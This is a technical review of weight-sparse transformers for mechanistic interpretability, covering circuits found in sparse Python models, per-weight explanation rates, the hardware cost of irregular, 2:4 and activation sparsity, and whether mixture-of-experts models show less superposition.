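The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they process up to 256 tokens at a time. The researchers trained them on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 base models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code. They hoped the simple code would bring out interesting circuits in small models, but they did not test this.

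Training differs from the usual procedure mainly in one extra operation at each step. AdamW, a standard algorithm for training transformers, first makes a small change to every weight to reduce the loss. The extra operation then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and they are 0.80, −0.50, 0.02 and 0.01 after AdamW's update, the last two go back to zero. They are still updated at the next step, so a connection can return, but only if a single update makes its weight one of the two largest in absolute value.

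The model starts out dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser models need larger updates, so the learning rate includes a factor that grows as the number of nonzero weights falls. Without that factor, the researchers found no benefit from reducing the number gradually. They also tried a smoother method from earlier work, which adds a penalty for nonzero weights to the loss, but it produced slightly worse models at every level of sparsity.

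Every matrix, including the embedding matrix, keeps the same fraction of its weights. If one weight in a hundred is nonzero, a neuron that could read 2,048 channels reads about 20, and at one in a thousand it would read only about two. The researchers therefore tried to leave every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer would go dead. They aren't sure they would use this rule again, because it made the loss worse and had no clear effect on interpretability.

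The models also have some activation sparsity. At each node location, they keep the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

The model deliberately keeps one part dense, a table with a number for every pair of tokens. The table adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the most recent token. A person can understand it without tracing circuits, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

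### Closing a string

The simplest circuit closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. The two versions of each prompt differ only in whether the string opens with a double or a single quote. The pruned circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Throughout the study, a node is a single neuron or channel.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the type to the last token, where it raises the score of the matching closing quote.

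As an example with invented numbers, suppose the string is 30 tokens long and the head gives the opening quote a matching score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. The head turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the quote gets $e^8/(e^8+29)$, or 99% of the attention. If the type neuron supplies +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the last token receives about +0.99 or −0.99, almost regardless of the text inside the string.

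This account assumes that the last token looks for a quote in the same way whatever that token is. Gao and colleagues tested this by holding the head's query, the signal that determines what it looks for, constant across all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. The constant is therefore a good but imperfect description of what the query does.

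A circuit of nine edges is easy to read once someone has found it. Finding it without knowing the task would be harder, because its two neurons and two attention channels (one for finding the quote and one for copying its type) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in the circuit. But 41 edges is few enough to go through by hand, and the researchers are optimistic that someone could work out the circuit just by following the weights.

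Some of the circuit's nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. On ordinary training text, one channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, and they say other nodes are not monosemantic.

### Counting brackets, and getting it wrong

In a harder task, the model has to close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit for this task uses averaging, which a programmer probably wouldn't do.

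The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in an early layer sums these channels and attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the share of tokens that are opening brackets. The head writes this number to one channel as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A later head is inactive when the number is low and makes the model more likely to output two closing brackets when it is high enough.

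Because an average depends on length, the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 tells them apart. If the nested list runs on to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1, and the model would probably close it with one bracket instead of two.

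Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full, unpruned model. On long nested lists, the model stopped predicting the double bracket, and the errors followed the strength of the nesting channel. They also caused the opposite error by placing a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list. These tests are better evidence than a low task loss because they confirmed a surprising prediction, drawn from the circuit, about the full model on new inputs. Drori showed that a circuit can reach a low loss by a method that the full model doesn't use.

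Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This suggests that they also average over the context, though they could fail on long lists for some other reason. If they do average, sparse models could help explain dense ones.

The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. To simplify the account, the researchers removed some parts they judged redundant and scaled up others by hand to compensate. They warn that careless use of this method can hide superposition. In one case, they replaced a signal that seemed redundant with a rescaled copy of an earlier one. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal, so most of the signal was a copy.

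The researchers also interpreted by hand a circuit that tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head finds that name and copies the type from there. The channels involved have 100 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could understand this circuit without examples of the task. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 are probably harder to explain.

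### What the sparsity gains and costs

Across all 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. This held at every level of task accuracy the researchers tried. Counting edges favours sparse models somewhat, but the difference is large.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss, as the theory of superposition would suggest. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both. Doubling a model's width gives most of its matrices four times as many entries, so training has many more places to put each nonzero weight. It also halves the average number of connections per neuron. Wider models could therefore reach combinations of loss and circuit size that narrower ones could not.

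Training on more text did not help in the same way. It usually enlarged the circuits as it lowered the loss, so the frontier stayed about where it was at the training budgets the researchers tried. This is a drawback of the approach, since training on more text is one of the main ways developers improve ordinary models.

A larger circuit can also have nodes that are easier to explain. The researchers restricted every activation in a circuit to two values and measured how much performance on the task fell. A node that passes this test is easier to explain because the explanation doesn't have to account for how strongly the node responds. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, and a node can fail the test and still be understandable. The nesting channel, for instance, takes one value outside a list, another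 inside one list and a third inside two.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones. Their circuits are easier to read because they are a sixteenth of the size, though the settings varied between experiments and the two figures may not describe the same models. Much of the extra compute is needed because chips handle scattered zeros badly. Some is due to the training method, which leaves many dead neurons and calculates updates even for weights that it will immediately set back to zero. Gao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement here, but they don't expect sparse models of this type ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

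The other limit is size, because the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Announcing the work, Leo Gao said the goal was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which has 175 billion weights. Even a model sparse enough to study might have very large circuits for complicated behaviour, and the researchers accept that some abilities may have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a less technical account of the same work, adds that large parts of the existing models' computation remain uninterpreted.

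### Explaining one weight at a time

The hand-drawn circuits cover only a few tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to find out how much of the rest of the model a person could understand by taking individual nonzero weights from the MLP layers and looking for a short description of when each one matters.

For each weight, the researchers ran the model with and without it and found the places in the text where its predictions changed most. They then gave a language model those places, with eight tokens of context on each side, and had it write short Python functions meant to pick them out. For example, a function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from". They generated 100 candidates per weight and kept the best.

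Two scores determine how good a description is. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Then put the weight back only in the places where the description $f$ is true, and call the resulting loss $\mathrm{CE}_f$. Finally, put it back only where the description is false, and call that loss $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$. The scores are

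$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the description is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The description therefore covers most of the places where the weight matters.

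A weight counts as interpretable if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse at most 0.25. A description that is true everywhere would pass trivially, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so the researchers also reject any description that is true in more than half of places. A description that is true in a random half of places would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

They tested four models. One was a Python model from Gao and colleagues with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two came from Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a sparse model with about 98% of its weights at zero and a dense one, both trained on simple stories. The last was Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

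| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample of text | Ten new samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. A weight counts there only if its average score over ten new text samples passes the threshold and is clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight could get by chance. Nearly all of the dense models' apparent successes fail this test. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share training data and architecture, and the sparse one's rate is about six times higher.

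The abstract gives a higher figure, 12 to 31% of weights, which matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the results on one new sample. Anyone who quotes the study should say which test the number comes from, because the Python model's rate can be 35% or 15% depending on the test.

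Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions also moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more. The order of the four models being compared stayed the same, so the comparison between sparse and dense is more reliable than any single percentage.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this is because they count the zeros. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, 15% of the remaining 1% is 0.15% of the total. The zeros simplify a model by leaving fewer connections to follow, but they don't make the remaining connections easier to understand.

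### The weights without an explanation

Under the robust test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 90% in the sparse story model have no reliable description. There are several possible reasons, with very different consequences.

Many of these weights have tiny effects. Among the weights whose removal changes the loss most, about a quarter in the sparse models are robustly interpretable, which is well above the overall rates. One neuron in the story model that responds to verbs of speech has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and 66 of them have effects too small for the method to measure. The 20 largest weights reveal more than the neuron's activation, which alone would have suggested a simple detector of speech verbs. Some respond to words like "said" and "whispered", others lower the neuron's activation for words like "thought", and several respond to commas and full stops. The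 other 66 could still matter in combination, but the study doesn't measure their joint effect.

The descriptions are also limited to small checks on nearby tokens, and most only look up the current token in a list. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing quote while the string is still open. The best score for this weight was −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. A weight that depended on how deeply a list is nested, or on whether a word refers to a person, could have a clear function and still fail the test, so the researchers regard their rates as a lower bound.

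The remaining possibility is that many weights take part in several unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues saw this in their own circuits, where concepts were often spread over a few nodes that also did other things. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in a sparse model, or that their models are still too narrow to avoid it. The per-weight study's results don't distinguish this possibility from the other explanations.

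Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, and tracing a circuit also requires knowing what the weight contributes. These results are therefore far from enough for someone who has to vouch for a whole model. They do show that a sizeable minority of a sparse model's connections have a consistent role across ordinary text, without anyone choosing a task first. Almost none of the dense models' connections passed the same test.

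### Attempts to go further in 2026

Scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Barez and colleagues list this and the extra compute as open problems in their 2026 survey. Some follow-up work uses the models OpenAI released instead of training new ones. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), for example, maps which neurons in a released Python model respond to particular programming concepts.

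Work on the released models also suggests that a behaviour may not have a single circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared a sparse model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, with the dense model closest to it in loss. It searched for circuits separately for each template, a particular wording of the prompt for a task. Circuits for different templates overlapped little in both models, so a full account of a behaviour might have to combine many small circuits. The comparison used circuits with about 5% of all edges, whether or not the task needed that many, so unnecessary edges may explain some of the difference between the circuits.

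*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger sparse models, with about 416 million weights, that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. The sparsest has 90% of its weights at zero. If that applies throughout, it has about 42 million nonzero weights, and a neuron that could read 2,048 channels reads about 205. The circuit diagrams for sparse models mostly come from a version with 75% of its weights at zero, where such a neuron would read about 512. These models are larger than most of OpenAI's, but their neurons have so many connections that they hardly test whether the very simple circuits persist in larger models.

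Starting from an already trained model takes less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices. Each unit reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The method chooses the nonzero entries so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix on a sample of text.

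The researchers did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping 26.8 million nonzero weights. Errors added up across layers, and the loss came to 3.90. Further training of only the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion, about 140 times as many. These counts exclude the text used to train GPT-2 small, which is fair only if the dense model already exists.

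The circuits in the two models were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, one of which was IOI, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt performance or even improved it. The converted model passed on all four tasks. This is weak evidence against sparse training at tens of millions of nonzero weights, because the model trained from scratch had only about 68% of its weights at zero, no activation sparsity and far less training text than OpenAI's dataset offers. That model may never have learned the two harder tasks well enough for removing a circuit to matter.

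In a separate test, Yan and colleagues factorized one matrix of GPT-2 small exactly, without making the factors sparse. The circuits then needed more edges to reach the same performance, so the sparse connections, and not just the new units, had made the circuits smaller. They found the same advantage over other methods of making readable units in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but they replaced only one matrix there and left the rest of the model dense.

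## What sparse models cost on real hardware

A model with only 1% of its weights nonzero needs about 1% of the multiplications of a dense model with the same dimensions. On a standard GPU, though, it usually runs no faster, because the chip multiplies by the zeros too. Some other kinds of sparsity do make models faster, but the studies that measured the speedup did not test whether the circuits got smaller.

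### Tiles and scattered zeros

Gao and colleagues explain the problem in an appendix. A GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has two kinds of arithmetic units. Its Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers, called tiles, with up to 128 by 256 entries. Its CUDA cores can work on individual numbers but are much slower. With 16-bit numbers, the Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

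To multiply a weight matrix by activations, the GPU copies a contiguous tile of weights from its main memory into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. The Tensor Cores then multiply it by a tile of activations, using each number many times before the GPU fetches the next tile. The GPU could easily skip tiles that contain only zeros, but there are almost none when the nonzero weights are in random positions. If 1% of the weights are nonzero, a 64-by-64 tile has on average about 41 nonzero weights among its 4,096, and the chance that it has none is below one in $10^{17}$.

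The alternative is to process only the nonzero weights, on the CUDA cores. The Tensor Cores are about 16.5 times faster (989 divided by 60), so the CUDA cores break even when they have 1/16.5 of the work, which means a density of about 6%. At a density of 1%, the CUDA cores would do a hundredth of the work but finish only about six times faster than the Tensor Cores.

The CUDA cores don't run at the full speed that calculation assumes, because they have to look up where each nonzero weight belongs and fetch the matching activation from a scattered location. Gao and colleagues found that sparse computation on CUDA cores was faster than dense computation on Tensor Cores only at densities below about 1%. If the Tensor Cores ran at full speed in that comparison, the CUDA cores ran at about a sixth of their own full speed. At the same efficiency, a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would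 run about ten times faster than a dense model of the same dimensions.

The break-even point also assumes that arithmetic is the bottleneck. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) reports speedups of up to 1.7 times on GPUs and 3 times on CPUs for versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with up to 70% of their weights set to zero. Even at 70%, the share of nonzero weights is 30%, far above the break-even point of 6%, so the speedup probably comes from memory. A model that generates text for one user has to read all its weights for every token. The chip spends much of its time waiting for them, and storing only the nonzero weights shortens the wait.

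### The parts of training that stay dense

Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step performs three multiplications of about the same size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Only the first two use the weights, so sparse weights don't reduce the work of the third, which multiplies activations by error signals. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

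Most of those gradients turn out not to matter, but the procedure has to compare all the updated weights to choose which to keep. Gao and colleagues think they could approximate this choice or spread it over many steps.

AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, including those that are currently zero. When the researchers kept averages only for the most important weights, the models trained noticeably worse.

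Starting with a dense model also takes a lot of compute. If the density falls steadily from 100% to 1% over the first half of training, it averages about 26% over the whole run. Hardware that skipped every zero would speed up training by less than four times, and by only about 2.5 times if the decline took 80% of the run. This extra compute may be avoidable, because some schedules that cut the density within the first few steps reached a similar final loss.

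To make the models more readable, the researchers used very small attention heads, with 16 channels each, which seemed more monosemantic. These small heads also slow the models down.

Gao and colleagues think the training problems can be solved, but they did not try to solve most of them because faster software would have made the experiments harder to change quickly. Their estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute therefore applies to research code that is largely unoptimized.

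### Two weights out of four

Nvidia's recent GPUs support one kind of weight sparsity, the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. The chip stores those two values and their positions and skips the other two. Because the pattern is regular, the Tensor Cores can still work on tiles. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts the predictable speedups from the 2:4 pattern with those from irregular sparsity, which general-purpose chips don't use well.

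The 2:4 pattern can at most double the speed, however sparse the matrix is. If 1% of the weights are nonzero and they are randomly placed, only about four groups in a million have more than two nonzero weights, so almost the whole matrix fits the pattern. But the chip still processes two entries per group, nearly all of them zeros. Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 on their models and generally gained less than the theoretical factor of two.

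*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of about 1.4 to 1.5 times for single matrix multiplications. To speed up the pretraining of models with 1 and 7 billion weights, it combines 2:4 sparsity in the weights with a different pattern for the activations. Applying 2:4 sparsity to both MLP matrices throughout training raised the smaller model's loss from 2.758 to 2.844. Following 30,000 sparse steps with 30,000 dense ones avoided this increase, giving a loss of 2.755 and an estimated training speedup of 1.35 times.

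That estimate comes from timing individual multiplications, not a whole training run. The estimated 1.39-times speedup for the larger model doesn't fit the paper's recipe. Only 10,000 of the model's 48,000 training steps were sparse, so training would have been at most 1.26 times faster even if those steps had taken no time.

The 2:4 pattern could be improved. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) compares patterns that all remove half the values. Allowing any eight of every sixteen values to be nonzero preserved twice as much accuracy as allowing two of every four, because it restricts the choice of values less. In the four models tested, removing activations also did less damage than removing the same share of weights.

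### Could a different chip solve the problem?

Gao and colleagues claim that no hardware will let weight-sparse models match the efficiency of dense multiplication. If a chip moves weights in tiles, it wastes memory bandwidth on zeros. If it moves them one at a time, it needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which leaves space for fewer arithmetic units on the chip.

Chip designers describe the same difficulty. According to *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026), chips for irregular sparsity need complex circuitry that takes up a lot of area, and their arithmetic units are often idle. As a compromise, *Sparse-on-Dense* (2026) proposes storing the weights in compressed form and unpacking them just before an ordinary dense multiplier, which saves memory traffic but not arithmetic. *VUSA* (2025) loads only the nonzero weights into the multipliers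 and uses extra hardware to send each multiplier the right input.

The best-known commercial chip for irregular sparsity comes from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer. Slides by Zheng, Song and colleagues describe cores that compute only when they receive nonzero data and devote half their area to memory. The analyst Linley Gwennap wrote in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* that the second-generation chip did fewer operations per watt and per unit of area than the leading GPUs. This fits the argument about space, although the large memory may explain as much of the difference as the support for sparsity.

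In *Introducing Sparse Llama*, a post about models with up to 70% of their weights at zero, Cerebras claims that its newer system made training up to eight times faster. Skipping 70% of the multiplications makes training at most 3.3 times faster, so the figure must involve sparser matrices or some other saving. *Onyx*, by Koul, Hsu and colleagues, describes a chip that Stanford researchers built for both sparse and dense work. In an article excerpted in Human Progress' *Better Hardware Could Turn Zeros into AI Heroes*, the Stanford group reports that the chip ran eight times as fast as a CPU on average and used a seventieth of the energy. That comparison doesn't show how the chip would perform against Tensor Cores.

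None of this refutes the claim, but the claim is only about how many operations a chip can do, not how many a model needs. Suppose a sparse model has 10 billion weights, of which 100 million are nonzero, and is as capable as a dense model with 100 million weights. On a standard GPU, the sparse model costs about 100 times as much to run as the dense one. On a chip that skips every zero but fits only a tenth as many arithmetic units, it costs ten times as much as the dense model does on the GPU. If the sparse model were as capable as a dense model with a billion weights, running it on that chip would cost the same as running the dense model on the GPU.

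So it matters how much capability each nonzero weight provides. Cerebras' *Creating Sparse GPT-3 Models with Iterative Pruning* (2022) reports removing 83.8% of the weights from a 1.3-billion-weight model with no increase in loss, after which the model needed a third as many operations. A specialised chip could therefore be up to three times less efficient per operation than a GPU and still run that model more efficiently overall. But the model kept about 16% of its weights, far more than the 1% or 0.1% at which Gao and colleagues found their small circuits, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold at those densities.

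### Skipping whole neurons

Hardware can take advantage of zero activations much more easily than zero weights. If a neuron outputs zero for a token, none of its outgoing weights affect the result, so the chip can skip them all at once. Those weights can be stored next to each other, so the chip doesn't have to locate scattered values to skip them.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) from Sakana AI and Nvidia used this in models with up to 2 billion weights. Like most recent models, theirs have a gate in their MLP layers. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, applies a ReLU to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the two. If the gate is zero, the chip can skip both the other number and the neuron's outgoing weights.

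To get more zeros, the researchers added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } |h|$$

Here $h$ is a neuron's output, and the average covers all neurons, layers and tokens. In a model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 neurons per layer, about 911 neurons were active per token without the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.00002$, fewer than 30 were active on average, so more than 99% of the activations were zero.

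Using these zeros to speed up computation required a new storage format. The usual format, ELL, packs each row's nonzero values at the start of the row, along with their positions. But a GPU computes a row in separate tiles, and no tile has access to the others' nonzero counts, so packing the row requires another pass over the data. The new format, TwELL, packs the values within each tile, so the program that computes the gates can pack their values before writing them to memory. A second program then reads the packed list and fetches only the active neurons' weights.

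During training, some tokens activate far more neurons than average, so the researchers store the rows for those tokens in dense form and the rest compactly. The results on H100 GPUs follow.

| Model size | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, sparse model | Change in running speed | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
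| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

A 20% gain is small for a layer with 99% zeros. The GPU still must compute every gate to find out which are zero, and the penalty doesn't reduce the computation in attention. If the MLP layers accounted for two-thirds of the arithmetic, skipping the zeros perfectly would make the whole model 1.8 times faster. Most of that speedup is lost because the dense model uses the Tensor Cores so well.

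The loss also rose by up to 2% at the penalties the researchers consider harmless. That may not be negligible, because in the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise of 0.4% was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. The gain could therefore be much smaller if the models were compared at exactly equal loss.

A team at Meta got larger speedups under narrower conditions. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, start from a trained model whose activation function rarely gives exact zeros. They change the function so that all negative inputs give zero, then continue training with an L1 penalty that adjusts itself until the model reaches a chosen sparsity. The gate accounts for one of the three matrices in each MLP layer and can't be skipped. If a share $s$ of the gates is zero, the number of operations therefore falls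 by a factor of

$$\frac{3}{3-2s},$$

which is 2.5 at 90% sparsity and can never exceed 3.

The LoPA design addresses this limit by reducing the computation in the gate itself. Each gate reads one channel of the residual stream directly and the rest through a narrow bottleneck, typically an eighth as wide as the stream. The other two matrices grow to keep the total number of weights the same. At 90% sparsity, this design reduces the number of operations by a factor of about six.

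In a model with 5.79 billion weights, the MLP layers ran 2.06 times faster on a GPU with an ordinary gate and 3.31 times faster with LoPA. These figures exclude attention and the rest of the model. On a CPU, the whole model ran 1.53 and 1.88 times faster, respectively. In a smaller model with 0.81 billion weights, the loss was 0.7% and 0.9% higher than in a dense model given the same amount of extra training.

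The speedups apply when the model generates one token at a time for one user. Companies with many users process several users' texts together, so the chip has to load every neuron that any of the texts uses. If each token uses a random 10% of the neurons, eight texts use 57% of them and 32 texts use 97%. Real texts share more neurons than that, but Lomeli and colleagues agree that batching reduces the speedup. Cetin and colleagues measured their 20% gain on batches.

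Some existing models have very sparse activations even without a sparsity penalty in training. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of the MLP activations in the 8-billion-weight model Nemotron-H were zero. It used this sparsity only to cut training memory by about 30% per token, and left the multiplications dense.

### Do the fast kinds of sparsity make circuits smaller?

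Cetin, Lomeli, Madhyastha and their colleagues measured loss, benchmark scores and speed, but not interpretability. We can only infer interpretability from how each kind of sparsity changes the network.

The 2:4 pattern is unlikely to make models much more interpretable. A neuron that could read 2,048 channels still reads up to 1,024 of them, compared with about 20 at a density of 1%. The models Madhyastha and colleagues trained don't keep the pattern, because their training ends with dense steps.

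Activation sparsity looks more promising. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, someone tracing a behaviour at one token would have to consider about 30 active neurons per layer instead of 900. But each neuron keeps all its connections, and one that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues found that keeping far fewer than a quarter of the activations worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size, and Cetin and colleagues kept less than one in a hundred. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gao's models also had sparse weights and limited the activations in attention as well as in the MLP layers.

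LoPA might even make circuits harder to read. Most of the information that controls the gates has to pass through a bottleneck an eighth as wide as the residual stream, and superposition is the natural way to fit many features into few dimensions.

Researchers could settle this at moderate cost by training several models of about half a billion weights on the Python code and vocabulary that Gao and colleagues used. One would be an ordinary dense model, several would have L1 penalties of different strengths, one would keep the 2:4 pattern to the end, and one would use LoPA. The researchers would adjust the models' sizes until all had the same loss on new text, then time each one on the same GPU for a single user and for a large batch.

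The researchers would then search every model for circuits on the same 20 tasks, using the same number of pruning runs and treating single neurons and channels as nodes. The search should remove edges as well as nodes, so the count doesn't favour sparse weights. They would also check for false circuits with new kinds of prompt, random replacement and a nonsense task.

If the L1 models ran faster than the dense model and also had smaller circuits that passed these tests, they would be both efficient and interpretable at that size. If their circuits were no smaller, the 30 active neurons per layer would make the computation on a single token easier to inspect, but wouldn't make a behaviour easier to understand.

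## Whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models let a chip skip idle neurons in large blocks, which suits ordinary GPUs. Developers already use the design widely because it saves compute, so it would serve both aims if it also made circuits easier to read. There is some evidence that neurons inside experts have clearer meanings than neurons in dense models. But the main studies cover neurons, features or whole experts, and none measures whether circuits get smaller.

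### How routing saves compute

The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them on any one token. In each of its 48 layers, 128 small experts replace the usual MLP. Each expert has 768 neurons, and each neuron has three weights for each of the residual stream's 2,048 channels, two for reading and one for writing. That makes 4.7 million weights per expert and about 29 billion across all experts. Each token goes to eight experts per layer, which together hold about 1.8 billion weights across all layers. Most of the other active weights are in attention, which every token uses.

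A small matrix called the router determines which experts are used. It multiplies the token's residual stream to give every expert a score. The layer keeps the eight highest scores and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of those eight experts' outputs. If the layer kept only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the reverse arrangement, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens.

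An expert's weights form dense matrices, so a GPU can group the tokens routed to one expert and multiply them in tiles on its Tensor Cores. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert receives 256 on average. Batching therefore doesn't undo the saving in arithmetic, as it can when every token activates its own scattered set of neurons. The GPU still needs enough memory for all 30 billion weights, and it works best when the experts receive about the same number of tokens, so many developers add a load-balancing term to the training loss that penalises uneven use.

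### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in MoE models because a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses little compute if its expert is usually inactive. Features in different experts also can't interfere with each other when only one expert is active.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy networks that squeeze 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The dense network had all 20 dimensions in one block. The others split them into 4 experts of five dimensions, 10 experts of two, or 20 experts of one. The measure of superposition was

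$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions per expert, $k$ is the number of active experts and $p_e$ is how much the router uses expert $e$. Each column of $W^e$ is the expert's direction for one feature. A column has a length of about 1 if the expert represents the feature and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of squares $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ roughly counts the features represented. An expert that stores ten features in five dimensions scores 2, and anything above 1 means superposition.

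The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. Part of this trend may come from the formula. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight. The probabilities add up to $k$, but the weights add up to 1, so if $p_e$ is the weight, dividing by $k$ would make superposition look $k$ times smaller than it is. The two descriptions agree only when one expert is active, as in the network with four experts. That network still had less superposition than the dense one, so the basic finding holds.

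The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This comparison puts the MoE networks at a disadvantage, because they used only four or five dimensions per input against the dense network's 20. In a second experiment, with just two or three features, the researchers added experts while keeping the active size equal, and both the average loss and the superposition fell. These toy results are consistent with routing helping both compute efficiency and interpretability, provided that memory for the extra experts is not a constraint.

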